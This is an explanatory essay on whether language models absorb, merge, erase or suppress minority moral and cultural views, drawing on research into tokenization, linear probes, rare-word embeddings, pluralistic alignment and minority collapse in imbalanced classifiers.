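# Whether language models absorb minority moral and cultural views into dominant ones

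## What it would mean for a minority view to be absorbed

Large language models learn from text that represents some peoples, dialects and moral outlooks more than others. Words that are rare in this text sometimes get a less distinct representation inside the model than common words do. Several authors argue that the same happens to the values, norms and dialects of minorities. On their account, a model not only produces minority views rarely but also changes them, usually into the nearest thing that the majority says or believes.

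Boisnard (2026) makes a strong version of the claim in *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, arguing that minority forms of language and culture become less distinct inside the model until they collapse into noise or are absorbed by "more stable attractors", the majority forms they resemble. The main example is Darija, the spoken Arabic of Morocco, whose representations supposedly drift toward those of Modern Standard Arabic. The proposed explanation is that training rewards a model for predicting text well on average. A small gain on a word that appears millions of times outweighs the same gain on a rare one, so the model becomes less precise about rare forms.

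The paper's measurements do not test this argument. They cover tokenization, the step that cuts a sentence into pieces (tokens) before the model processes it, and the main set uses ten sentences in parallel versions. With GPT-4.1, the average sentence took 7.1 tokens in English, 11.5 in Modern Standard Arabic and 11.3 in Darija in Arabic script. With Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, the figures were 8.4, 33.1 and 29.1. Arabic takes more tokens than English, which affects price and how much text fits into a prompt. But Darija in Arabic script takes no more than Modern Standard Arabic, although Boisnard describes the problem as worse for Darija. (In Latin letters, Darija takes more tokens than Modern Standard Arabic with OpenAI's tokenizer and fewer with Mistral's.) Token counts also cannot show where a Darija sentence ends up inside the model. Boisnard relies on other people's work to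 support the absorption claim, including a study of "dimensional collapse" under a different kind of training, which Boisnard applies "by geometric analogy". The claim may still be true, but it needs evidence from outside this paper.

Other versions of the claim place the loss elsewhere. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) attributes it to next-token prediction, which on this view smooths over outliers and reinforces dominant patterns. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) places it later, in fine-tuning on cultural values, where dominant signals supposedly crowd out marginal ones because the representation has too few independent dimensions for both.

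### How a language model arrives at an answer

A model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token position. The running sum to which each layer adds is called the residual stream. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that the state at one position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones, and that the answer comes from the state at the last position after the last layer. Whatever the model has worked out about a text can therefore affect the answer only if it reaches that position.

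The readout then turns this final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Every token $y$ in the vocabulary has a list of numbers of its own, $u_y$, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give the step in a form equivalent to

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h(x)\cdot u_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(h(x)\cdot u_{y'})}$$

where $h(x)$ is the final hidden state for the input $x$. Two hidden states can lie far apart and still produce exactly the same probabilities, if the difference between them has the same product with every $u_y$. So a model can encode a difference between two views and never write it.

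Developers set all these numbers by training. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token of a text, and the loss for each prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a survey asks the adults of some country whether a family may sell land that it inherited. Seventy percent say yes, and 30 percent say no because the living only keep the land in trust for their ancestors and descendants. If the pretraining text contains these answers in the same proportion, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 on the answer, and a model that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39. The pretraining loss therefore penalizes a model for dropping the minority answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) makes this point in general terms, and it counts against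 the blanket claim that next-token prediction smooths outliers away. Smoothing could still occur for other reasons. The model may have too little capacity, or too few examples, to learn the minority view properly. And a system that always picks the most likely token will answer "yes" every time, even when the model's probabilities match the survey exactly.

A pretrained model continues text but follows instructions poorly. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model further on example answers. In preference tuning, a person or an automated system picks the better of two answers, and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a separate model to score answers, while direct methods such as DPO train on the pairs themselves.

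Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an idea of the relative sizes of the training stages, because its developers released the data and checkpoints from each one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens of selected material, an extension to long documents, SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks that include some with checkable answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the SFT and DPO stages of this recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for SFT and 150,000 pairs for DPO. The pairs are a very small share of the training data, but they directly affect which of several possible answers the model writes.

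### What a linear probe shows

To test whether the hidden states contain a view, researchers usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes $Wh + b$ from a hidden state $h$. For the land question, they might collect statements that appeal to ancestors and statements that appeal to the owner's rights, record the model's hidden states for each, fit $W$ and $b$ on some of the statements and test on the rest. High accuracy means that a linear boundary separates the two sets of hidden states, at that layer of that model and for statements of that kind.

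Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A probe can establish that a model represents the difference between a minority view and a dominant one, but it takes an intervention to establish that the model uses that difference. The usual intervention is activation patching, in which the researcher replaces part of the hidden state in one run with the corresponding part from another run and checks whether the output changes.

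A probe can also succeed just by detecting a word, such as "ancestors", that appears in only one side's statements. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard guard against this, a control task in which researchers give word types random labels. If a probe learns the random labels as easily as the real ones, its success shows only that it can memorize.

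A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) warns that information a linear probe misses at one position may be at another position, or at the same position in nonlinear form. The model may also represent the information in different terms from the researcher's. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 percent. A more flexible probe would detect more, but it might learn the task by itself instead of reading the answer from the model. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports no consensus on how complex a probe should be.

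### Four things that "absorbed" can mean

*Absorption* in the strict sense means that the model represents or expresses a minority view as a specific, more common view that resembles it. In the land example, suppose many of the 70 percent add that all the heirs must agree to the sale. This condition resembles the minority's reason because both involve the rest of the family, so an absorbing model would turn "the land is not ours to sell" into "ask your brothers first". It should mistake the minority view for this similar view more often than for equally common but less similar ones, and more often than it makes the reverse mistake. Without these comparisons, researchers cannot distinguish absorption from a tendency to give the most frequent answer.

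In *mutual collapse*, several rare views become indistinguishable from one another without moving toward a widely held one. Suppose a second small group objects to the sale because the land belongs to the village. Under mutual collapse, a probe would separate both objections from the majority's view but not from each other. Boisnard's "dimensional collapse", in which the representations of minority languages crowd into a small part of the available space, seems at least as likely to produce mutual collapse as to produce absorption.

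*Erasure* means that the model holds no usable trace of the view. It is the hardest of the four to establish, because failing to find a trace doesn't prove that there is none. A persuasive case would need to show that several kinds of probe do no better than a control at any layer, that the model misses the view even when a user includes it in a list of choices, and that a few training examples help no more than they do for a made-up view. Writers on culture often use the word more loosely. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) uses a definition that counts omission, trivialization and simplification as erasure, and treats "cultural flattening", a narrowed picture of a culture, as a contributor to it.

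In *output suppression*, the model encodes the minority view but seldom writes it in open-ended answers. Probes can detect the view, and asking for it directly or patching a hidden state can bring it back. Suppression and absorption can occur together, since a model may encode the minority's reason distinctly and still write the heirs' proviso in its place.

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) offers a scheme for part of this. The study tests 18 open models on mythology and classifies each item by whether a probe recovers the culture and whether the model writes the right name. An item is "Preserved" if both succeed, "SurfaceLuck" if only the name is right, and "DecodingSuppressed" if only the probe succeeds. "DecodingSuppressed" corresponds to output suppression, although the wrong name may be any culture's, not just a dominant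 neighbor's. Items that fail both tests are "RepresentationallyFlat", a category that combines absorption, mutual collapse and erasure. Distinguishing these three requires looking at the wrong answers the probe and the model gave.

Here are five invented models, each of which receives the land question a thousand times.

| Model | Answers | The minority's reason in the hidden states | Reply to a request for the minority's case |
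|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 700 yes, 300 no | Distinct | The land is a trust for ancestors and descendants |
| Absorbing | 1,000 yes, 300 of them "if all the heirs agree" | Coincides with the heirs' proviso | All the heirs should agree first |
| Merging | 700 yes, 300 no | Distinct from the majority's view, identical with the village objection | Ancestors in some replies, the village in others |
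| Erasing | 1,000 yes | No trace | General remarks about sentimental value |
| Suppressing | 990 yes, 10 no | Distinct | The land is a trust for ancestors and descendants |

If we count only yes and no answers, the merging model scores as well as the faithful one, and the absorbing model scores the same as the erasing one. We need the other two columns to distinguish the models in each pair.

### A minority of what

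The 30 percent are a minority of their country's population, but their view could still be the more common one in the training text if they write much more than everyone else. They may also be rare or missing among the annotators who compare answers for preference tuning, and models sometimes take the place of human annotators. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the Olmo 3 developers built 125,000 of their preference pairs by having a large model, Qwen3-32B, write the preferred answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, write the rejected answer. GPT-4.1 judged the answers for another part of the data. A view can be common both in a country and on the web and still not be favored by the people or models that determine which answers are preferred.

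Conversely, some views are scarce in the text even though most people in a very large country hold them. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report on a survey of 25 countries, found that 65 percent of Indian adults consider divorce morally unacceptable and 76 percent say the same of drinking alcohol, compared with 23 and 16 percent of American adults. India and Nigeria are the only countries surveyed where a majority objects to divorce, so that view is in the minority in the other 23.

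Much pretraining text comes from the web. W3Techs reports that English is the content language of 49.6 percent of websites (*Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, 2026) and Hindi of less than 0.1 percent (*Usage of Hindi as content language broken down by web panels*, 2026). OBDILCI (2025), an observatory of languages on the internet, gives a much higher estimate for Hindi, 3.77 percent of web content, against 5.68 percent of the world's speakers. It estimates that English has 20.08 percent of the content and 14.13 percent of the speakers. For the most visited sites, it puts Hindi's share at 0.75 percent. The estimates for Hindi differ by a factor of more than thirty, but all of them are below its share of the world's speakers.

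Language is only a rough proxy for opinion. Indians also write in English and in many other Indian languages, and someone writing in English may report the Indian view of divorce without holding it. A model could learn from such articles that many Indians object to divorce, even if its training data contained very few examples of people making the objection themselves.

### Three kinds of pluralism

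Sorensen and colleagues define three standards, all called pluralism, for what a model should do with the 30 percent.

A model is *Overton-pluralistic* if its response to a question $x$ presents the whole set $W(x)$ of reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A model is *steerably pluralistic* with respect to a set of perspectives if, for each perspective $a$ in the set, it gives an answer that faithfully reflects $a$ when a user asks for one. And a model is *distributionally pluralistic* with respect to a population $G$ if it gives each answer as often as the members of $G$ do:

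$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x)$$

The faithful model in the table meets the distributional standard and can give either side's view on request. It fails the Overton standard because each of its thousand answers contains only one view. The suppressing model is steerable but misses the distributional target by 29 points. Its developers could train it to reply that most people in the country say yes and about three in ten say no, and to give both reasons. It would then be Overton-pluralistic but still not distributionally pluralistic, because nobody in the survey gave that answer. The merging model meets the distributional standard as long as the survey records only yes and no, but it fails the steerable standard because it cannot keep to the minority's own reason. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a single model may be unable to meet all three standards.

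Each standard has drawbacks. Overton pluralism needs someone to decide what counts as reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance. Steering a model by broad labels such as nationality can produce stereotypes. Distributional pluralism reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. It can also conflict with usefulness. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, reports that pretrained models match distributions better and are easier to steer than instruction-tuned ones, but follow instructions badly.

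The distributional standard also assumes a reference population, but nobody has settled which one applies to a general-purpose assistant. A model should call divorce wrong 65% of the time if the reference population is Indian adults, but only 23% of the time if it is American adults.

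## Where rare words and names sit among common ones

Boisnard claims that Darija drifts toward Modern Standard Arabic. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this question, about single words, for much longer. If rarity leads to absorption, a rare word should be unusually close to some common word that resembles it. Most studies instead find rare words among unrelated words or clustered with other rare ones.

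### Embeddings and cosine similarity

When a language model reads a token, it first looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training. The readout has a list of its own for each token, the $u_y$ in the readout formula, and some models use one table for both purposes. Researchers treat two tokens as similar if their embeddings point in similar directions, and they usually measure this by cosine similarity:

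$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles, whatever their lengths.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose "Beijing" has the embedding (4, 3) and "China" has (3, 4). Both have length 5, and their dot product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. "Peking", an older and rarer name for Beijing, has (0.4, −0.3). Its cosine is 0.28 with "Beijing" and 0 with "China", but 0.96 with "quickest", which has (0.3, −0.4). This "Peking" is *isolated* because it lies far from related common words and its nearest neighbor is unrelated in meaning. Isolation is close to the opposite of absorption. A high cosine between "Peking" and "Beijing" would not prove absorption, since they name the same city. To show absorption,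 a researcher would have to find that rare words lie closer to related common words than human ratings of meaning would suggest.

Cosines also have to be read against a baseline. *LLaCO* (2026) takes 4,096 random tokens from each of eight open models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compares them with the rest of that model's vocabulary. Most pairs have cosines near zero, and a few neighbors are much closer.

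In other models all the embeddings share a common shift, which makes them all look similar. If we subtract (3, 3) from "Beijing" and "China" in the example, we get (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine falls from 0.96 to 0. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, trace the shift to Adam, the usual algorithm for updating a language model's numbers. At each training step, the updates computed from the loss at the readout sum to zero across the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent doesn't move the average embedding. Adam enlarges the updates for rare tokens relative to those for frequent ones, so the sum is no longer zero and the average drifts.

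To test this, they trained models of 125 to 760 million parameters with standard Adam and with a version that scales all tokens alike. The correlation between embedding cosines and human ratings of word similarity was 0.03 to 0.16 with standard Adam and 0.55 to 0.58 with the modified version. At least in small models, much of the crowding comes from the optimizer, so crowded embeddings are weak evidence that the model has confused the words.

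### Isolation

The best-known evidence on rare words comes from Gong, He and colleagues (2018). *FRAGE* examined embeddings from word2vec, an early method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, and from an English–German translation model. It counted the most frequent 20 percent of the vocabulary as popular and the rest as rare. More than 90 percent of the nearest neighbors of rare words were also rare, and usually unrelated in meaning. The neighbors of "Peking" included "quickest", "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" and "China" were far away.

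The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because rare words made up 80 percent of the vocabulary and would make up about 80 percent of randomly chosen neighbors. The neighbors' unrelated meanings are better evidence, although the researchers hand-picked the words that *should* have been close. They attribute the pattern to how many updates each word's embedding receives. All embeddings start near the origin, and those of popular words move about twice as far from it during training as those of rare words.

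*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) finds a similar contrast by swapping tokens for their nearest neighbors. Common tokens tend to have neighbors with similar meanings, so swapping them changes the text's representation little, while swapping rarer tokens changes it more. If a rare word had been absorbed into the common ones, it would have a close neighbor among them, and swapping it should change the representation less.

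Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, followed the process in two larger models with hundreds of public checkpoints, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. They split the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups by frequency and compared the distances between words in each group at the random start and at the end of training. Only the top 100 words had lost all trace of their starting values. Even the less frequent words in this sample are quite common, so the result gives little direct evidence about very rare ones. Over training, words of similar frequency rank moved closer together, which is hard to reconcile with rare words generally drifting toward frequent ones.

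In the last 85 percent of training, the word pairs that moved closer together most were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. The pairs that moved apart most were made up of common words such as "of" and fragments such as "teasp".

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each token's embedding strays from its own average position after the early phase of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, frequent tokens stayed nearly fixed while rare ones moved around, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In EuroBERT, a multilingual family whose developers balanced the languages in its data, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. Rare words can move around more and still keep more of their starting positions. Papadimitriou and Prince found that a rare word moves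 further each time it occurs, but a few large steps back and forth need not carry it far from where it began. This movement also makes a rare word's position less reliable, but it doesn't bring the word any closer to a common neighbor.

### Mutual collapse among the rarest tokens

The embeddings in the readout behave differently, because every token's embedding changes at every step, even if the token does not occur. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, split the update for a rare token into its parts. In simplified form, plain gradient descent moves the readout embedding $u_r$ of a token $r$ by an amount proportional to

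$$\sum_{i:\,y_i=r}(1-p_{r|i})\,h_i\;-\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq r}p_{r|i}\,h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the final hidden state at position $i$, $y_i$ is the token that actually came next, and $p_{r|i}$ is the probability that the model gave to $r$. The first sum pulls the embedding toward contexts in which $r$ occurs. The second pushes it away from all the others.

Tokens that never occur get only the push, which is nearly the same for all of them, so they should end up pointing the same way, which is mutual collapse. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used this common direction to find tokens that had rarely appeared in a model's training data. In OLMo 7B, a token's distance from the direction tracked how often it occurred, at all frequencies and not only among unused tokens. They then prompted various models to repeat tokens. The models typically failed on 0.1 to 1 percent of their vocabulary,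 which comes close to erasure. Many of these tokens are leftovers such as code and pieces of usernames, though GPT-2 also had some undertrained non-English tokens.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of the push in a small six-layer model. The embeddings of the rarest 20 percent of tokens crowded together first, followed by those of the frequent tokens. Rare and frequent embeddings became more alike only after the rare ones had degenerated, so any influence seems to have run from the rare tokens to the frequent ones. Weakening the push on rare tokens cut the model's perplexity on them from 439 to 75 (lower means better predictions) and left overall perplexity at 15.5. The number of different rare tokens in its generated text rose from 91 to 345, compared with 300 in human text. Evidently the model had enough examples to learn these tokens much better than it did under the standard training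 rule.

Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, looked for a similar merger deeper inside a model of one billion parameters. They estimate that over 200 billion training tokens, the input embedding of one of the rarest tokens receives about 1,660 updates and a very common one 1.66 billion. They inserted pairs such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" into the same template sentences and measured the distance between the hidden states. The distance stayed near zero through most layers and grew only in the last few. They conclude that a distinction lost in the middle layers can't be recovered. But the growth at the end suggests that the distinction was still there, though small, because identical states after identical preceding text would have stayed identical in every later layer. The pair "their" and "there" showed the same pattern, so rarity can't be the whole cause. Words that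 fit the same slot get similar states even when neither is dominant.

### Where frequent words do intrude

The result that most resembles a pull toward common words comes from comparing contexts. In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, over about 117 million tokens of Wikipedia and stored the hidden state before each token. For tokens that occurred fewer than ten times, the nearest stored state usually came before a different token. In one example, the context called for "FreeBSD", an operating system, but the three nearest states came before "the", "Perl" and "a".

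"Perl" is at least another computing term, but "the" and "a" are just common words. Neighbors from other tokens are also to be expected when a token has only six of the 117 million entries. The hidden state still contained enough information for GPT-2 XL's ordinary readout to give "FreeBSD" a probability of 0.32, compared with 0.03 for a prediction from the stored neighbors.

The readout itself favors frequent tokens. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, found that frequent tokens appear among the likely continuations of many contexts, and that models constantly give them high probability. They regard this as a reasonable way of guessing, but it can go too far. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) measures how often a model rates an ungrammatical sentence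 made of frequent tokens as more likely than a grammatical one with rare tokens. Training that spread each token's learning signal over others with a similar grammatical role could remove this bias. Such a bias would produce output suppression more readily than absorption, because it favors whatever is frequent, whether or not it resembles the rare item.

### Country names in BERT

All this evidence concerns words in general. The main studies of the names of peoples and places use BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. BERT produces a different hidden state each time a word occurs, so a word corresponds to a cloud of points.

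Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, trained linear probes to identify which of 1,000 words a hidden state came from, using one training example per word. The probes were wrong in 3 percent of cases for words that appeared 100 to 1,000 times in BERT's training data, and in 40 percent for words that appeared more than ten million times. Frequent words have more senses, which explains part of the gap. Their hidden states also spread over a larger region, whose radius correlated with log frequency at 0.63. Rare words were thus easier to identify and had less varied hidden states, which counts against the idea that models generally erase rare words or merge them with one another.

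The results for country names were less reassuring. Across ten sentences for each name, "Canada" had a cosine of at least 0.7 with 6 other countries on average, "Kenya" with 31 and "Algeria" with 37. The regional pattern remained when the researchers put all the names into identical sentences. A second study, *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022), examined the 134 country names that BERT handles as single tokens. The average cosine between a country and all the others tended to fall as its GDP rose, with a correlation of −0.28. The average cosine was 0.610 among the least frequent tenth of names and 0.582 among the most frequent tenth. Zhou and colleagues conclude that BERT is more likely to conflate poorer countries with one another, as Western journalists sometimes do with African countries.

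This is the best evidence for mutual collapse among names that matter socially, but frequency explains only 8 percent of the variation in average cosine. Cosine also understates the similarity of frequent words. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared pairs of sentences containing the same word. For the most frequent words, human judges found the same meaning in 54 percent of pairs, while a cosine threshold classified only 25 percent as the same. Some of the apparent distinctness of a name like "France" may therefore come from the measure. A high cosine also doesn't mean that BERT cannot tell two countries apart, because two small clouds of embeddings can lie close together without overlapping.

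The study of richer countries also tested how well BERT could restore country names blanked out of Wikipedia sentences. It restored 42 percent of the frequent names and 26 percent of the infrequent ones. When completing a sentence about the poorest country in the world, it produced China, India and Brazil, which are frequent names but not the ones most similar to Burundi or Somalia. If BERT absorbed rare names into similar common ones, it would be more likely to replace Burundi with a better-known neighbor, such as Kenya, than with China.

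### Names without an embedding of their own

Many rare words in current models have no single embedding that could drift, because the tokenizer splits them. For example, "Emily" may be one token and "Emilee" two. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked nearly half a million first names from Florida voter records against 12 tokenizers. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all of them. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 47.2 percent of those associated with white people were single tokens in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6 percent of those associated with Black people. The names' frequency and length did not fully account for the difference.

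They then matched single-token names with split names of similar frequency and length from the same demographic group, and examined the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B. In a hiring prompt, for instance, they measured how much probability the model gave to adjectives that suggest competence. Single-token names scored higher on average in all four settings. The gaps were large in Qwen, tiny in Llama and mixed in Ministral, and two of the four average gaps had reversed at the output. So splitting a name affects what a model associates with it, but this isn't evidence that the model treats "Emilee" as "Emily", since Nayeem and Rafiei did not compare split names with their common lookalikes. In BERT, at least, splitting did not make words hard to identify. The 2021 probes erred on 4 percent of split words and 17 percent of whole ones.

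### From words to values

The sentence "the land is not ours to sell" contains only common words, so training has updated the embedding of every token in it a very large number of times. The minority view it expresses has no embedding of its own that training could neglect. The combination of words may be rare, but the layers that interpret it also process all other text. Texts about trusts, inheritance or duties to the dead could therefore strengthen the model's grasp of the view, even if they never mention selling land. They could also pull it toward something more familiar, and we can't tell from counts of single words which effect occurs.

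*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a token's embedding is only a starting point, which current models change according to the surrounding words. People can express one view in many wordings, so a model that handles one of them badly may still handle the others well. Opposite views often share nearly all their words. For example, "a family may sell inherited land" differs from its denial by a single "not". Comparing whole texts does not entirely solve this. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that text embeddings from language models are often excessively similar to one another and align with frequent tokens that carry little meaning. A high cosine similarity between a minority statement and a majority one might reflect only this shared alignment.

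Views resemble categories of examples more than they resemble words, and a theorem on minority collapse predicts that rare categories merge under certain conditions. The word studies apply most directly to views that depend on a particular term, such as the name of a rite or a legal concept in a language with few speakers. A model that has barely learned the term may not connect it with the view. A user who asks about the rite by name would then get a vague or unrelated answer, even if the model could discuss the same idea in ordinary words.

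## When training theory predicts that rare categories merge

A classifier trained on very uneven data can stop distinguishing its rare categories from one another. Researchers have proved that this happens in a simplified network and calculated how uneven the data must be. The proof concerns rare categories merging with each other rather than into dominant ones, and language models meet few of its conditions, so it offers little support for the claim that models absorb minority views. A separate theory, about how networks store more features than they have dimensions, comes closer to describing absorption.

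### Minority collapse

In a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, the last layer, like a language model's readout, holds a vector $w_k$ for each class $k$. It scores an image for that class by the product of $w_k$ and the image's final hidden state $h$. The earlier layers, which turn the image into $h$, are very hard to analyze, so *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) leaves them out. In its simplified model, training can give each example any hidden state, subject only to a cap on the average squared length of the hidden states and another on that of the class vectors. The usual justification is that a large enough network can map its training images to almost any hidden states.

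If all classes have equally many examples, the best solution is symmetrical. Every example of a class gets the same hidden state, and the class vectors point as far apart as they can, with a cosine of −0.11 between any two of the ten. Fang and colleagues then gave some classes $R$ times as many examples as the others. As $R$ grows, the vectors of the rare classes move closer together, and they proved that the difference between any two shrinks to zero as $R$ goes to infinity. When they solved the model numerically, the vectors became identical at a finite $R$. They call this *minority collapse*. Past that point, the network gives every rare class the same probability, whatever the image.

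The same thing happened in real image networks trained on uneven versions of two standard datasets. In one experiment, each rare class stayed at five or six images while images were added only to the frequent classes. When the frequent classes had 1,000 times as many images as the rare ones, the network did worse on new images of the rare classes.

The pull and push terms in the readout's update help to explain this. For two rare classes $r$ and $s$, each training step changes the difference between their vectors in proportion to

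$$\sum_{i:\,y_i=r}h_i\;-\sum_{i:\,y_i=s}h_i\;-\;\sum_{i}(p_{r|i}-p_{s|i})\,h_i$$

The first two sums, which pull the vectors apart, include only the few examples of $r$ and $s$. The last sum runs over all examples, most of which belong to frequent classes. Each frequent example pushes harder on whichever rare vector gives it the higher score, which tends to make the two vectors more alike. Longer vectors also allow more confident predictions, but their length is capped, and the network lowers its average loss more by using the available length to tell frequent classes apart than to separate rare ones.

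### The threshold

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found exactly where the collapse begins. They replaced the caps with a penalty on length, a form of regularization, so that training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log p_{y_i|i}\;+\;\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\sum_{k}\lVert w_k\rVert^2\;+\;\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_i\rVert^2$$

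plus a penalty on the biases, which are constants that the network adds to each class's score. Here $N$ is the total number of examples, and $\lambda=\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ measures the overall strength of the penalty on length. If each rare class has $n_B$ examples, the rare classes merge when

$$\lambda > \frac{\sqrt{n_B}}{N}$$

To see where this comes from, suppose two rare classes share one vector, and we separate them slightly along an unused direction. We move their class vectors by $+a$ and $-a$, and the hidden states of their examples by $+c$ and $-c$. For each of these $2n_B$ examples, the score of the correct class rises by $ac$ and that of the other rare class falls by $ac$, which lowers the loss on the example by about $ac$. The average loss therefore falls by about $2n_B\,ac/N$. The penalty rises by $\lambda_W a^2+n_B\lambda_H c^2$, which is at least $2\lambda\sqrt{n_B}\,ac$.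 Separating the classes helps only if the loss falls by more than the penalty rises, so $\lambda$ must be below $\sqrt{n_B}/N$. The frequent classes affect this condition only by increasing $N$, which reduces the rare examples' share of the average loss but leaves the penalty for separating them unchanged.

Hong and Ling trained an image network on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, using five classes of 500 examples and five of 100. $N$ is therefore 3,000, and the threshold is $\sqrt{100}/3{,}000$, or 0.0033. They tried various penalties, and the five rare classes merged at 0.0033, as predicted. With a penalty of 0.005, the rare classes merged when each frequent class had only 300 examples, a ratio of three to one.

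The theory was less accurate about when *all* the classes merge. With three frequent and seven rare classes, it predicted that this would happen at 0.0102, but in the network it happened somewhere between 0.0086 and 0.0094. Hong and Ling conclude that the simplified model only partly explains real networks.

The threshold depends on both the ratio and the number of examples in a rare class. When Hong and Ling let the dataset grow at a fixed ratio and held $N\lambda$ constant, the effect of imbalance disappeared in the limit and the class vectors returned to the symmetrical arrangement. So if a language makes up a tiny share of a very large training set, we can't tell from that share alone whether this mechanism would affect it.

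### What the merged classes resemble

Suppose the network has just passed the threshold, and we show it an example of a rare class. Leaving biases aside, Hong and Ling's solution gives every rare class the same positive score and every frequent class the same negative one. These scores show that the example is rare, but not which rare class it belongs to. In the land question, the network would not distinguish the objection on behalf of the ancestors from the objection on behalf of the village, but it would still distinguish both from "ask your brothers first". With a stronger penalty, all these scores can fall to zero. The biases then determine the answer, and they can favor the frequent classes, but equally for all frequent classes of the same size.

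The simplified model could not have produced absorption. Training can assign any hidden state to any example, so the content of the examples has no effect, and no rare class resembles one frequent class more than another. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a version that allows only non-negative hidden states. In that version, the average hidden states of the classes are at right angles to one another and class size affects only their lengths, so a rare class is still no closer in direction to one frequent class than to another.

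### Without the penalty

The collapse also depends on regularization. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, proved that without it, the best solution keeps the rare classes separate at every finite ratio. If half of the $K$ classes are rare, the cosine between two rare class vectors is

$$\frac{R-7}{R-7+2K\left(2+\sqrt{(R+1)/2}\right)}$$

For ten classes this gives −0.11 when the data are balanced, 0.34 at a ratio of 100, 0.67 at 1,000 and 0.99 at a million. The vectors get closer as the imbalance grows, but slowly, and they never coincide. Up to a common scale, the scores don't depend on class frequency at all. Every training example gets $1-1/K$ for its own class and $-1/K$ for every other class.

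Developers of language models commonly use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so the case without regularization is an idealization. The strength of the penalty makes a large difference. In the image experiments by Fang and colleagues, collapse occurred at a ratio of around 100 with a weight decay of 0.005, but took a ratio of more than 1,000 with 0.0005. Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe the best solution but do not prove that ordinary training reaches it. In their experiments, training approached it more slowly as the imbalance grew.

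A network can also separate its rare training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. At a ratio of 100, their network classified all its CIFAR10 training images correctly but misclassified 98 percent of new images from the rare classes and 10 percent from the frequent ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error on rare classes was only 6 percent at the same ratio. Rarity evidently does much more harm when the categories are hard to tell apart.

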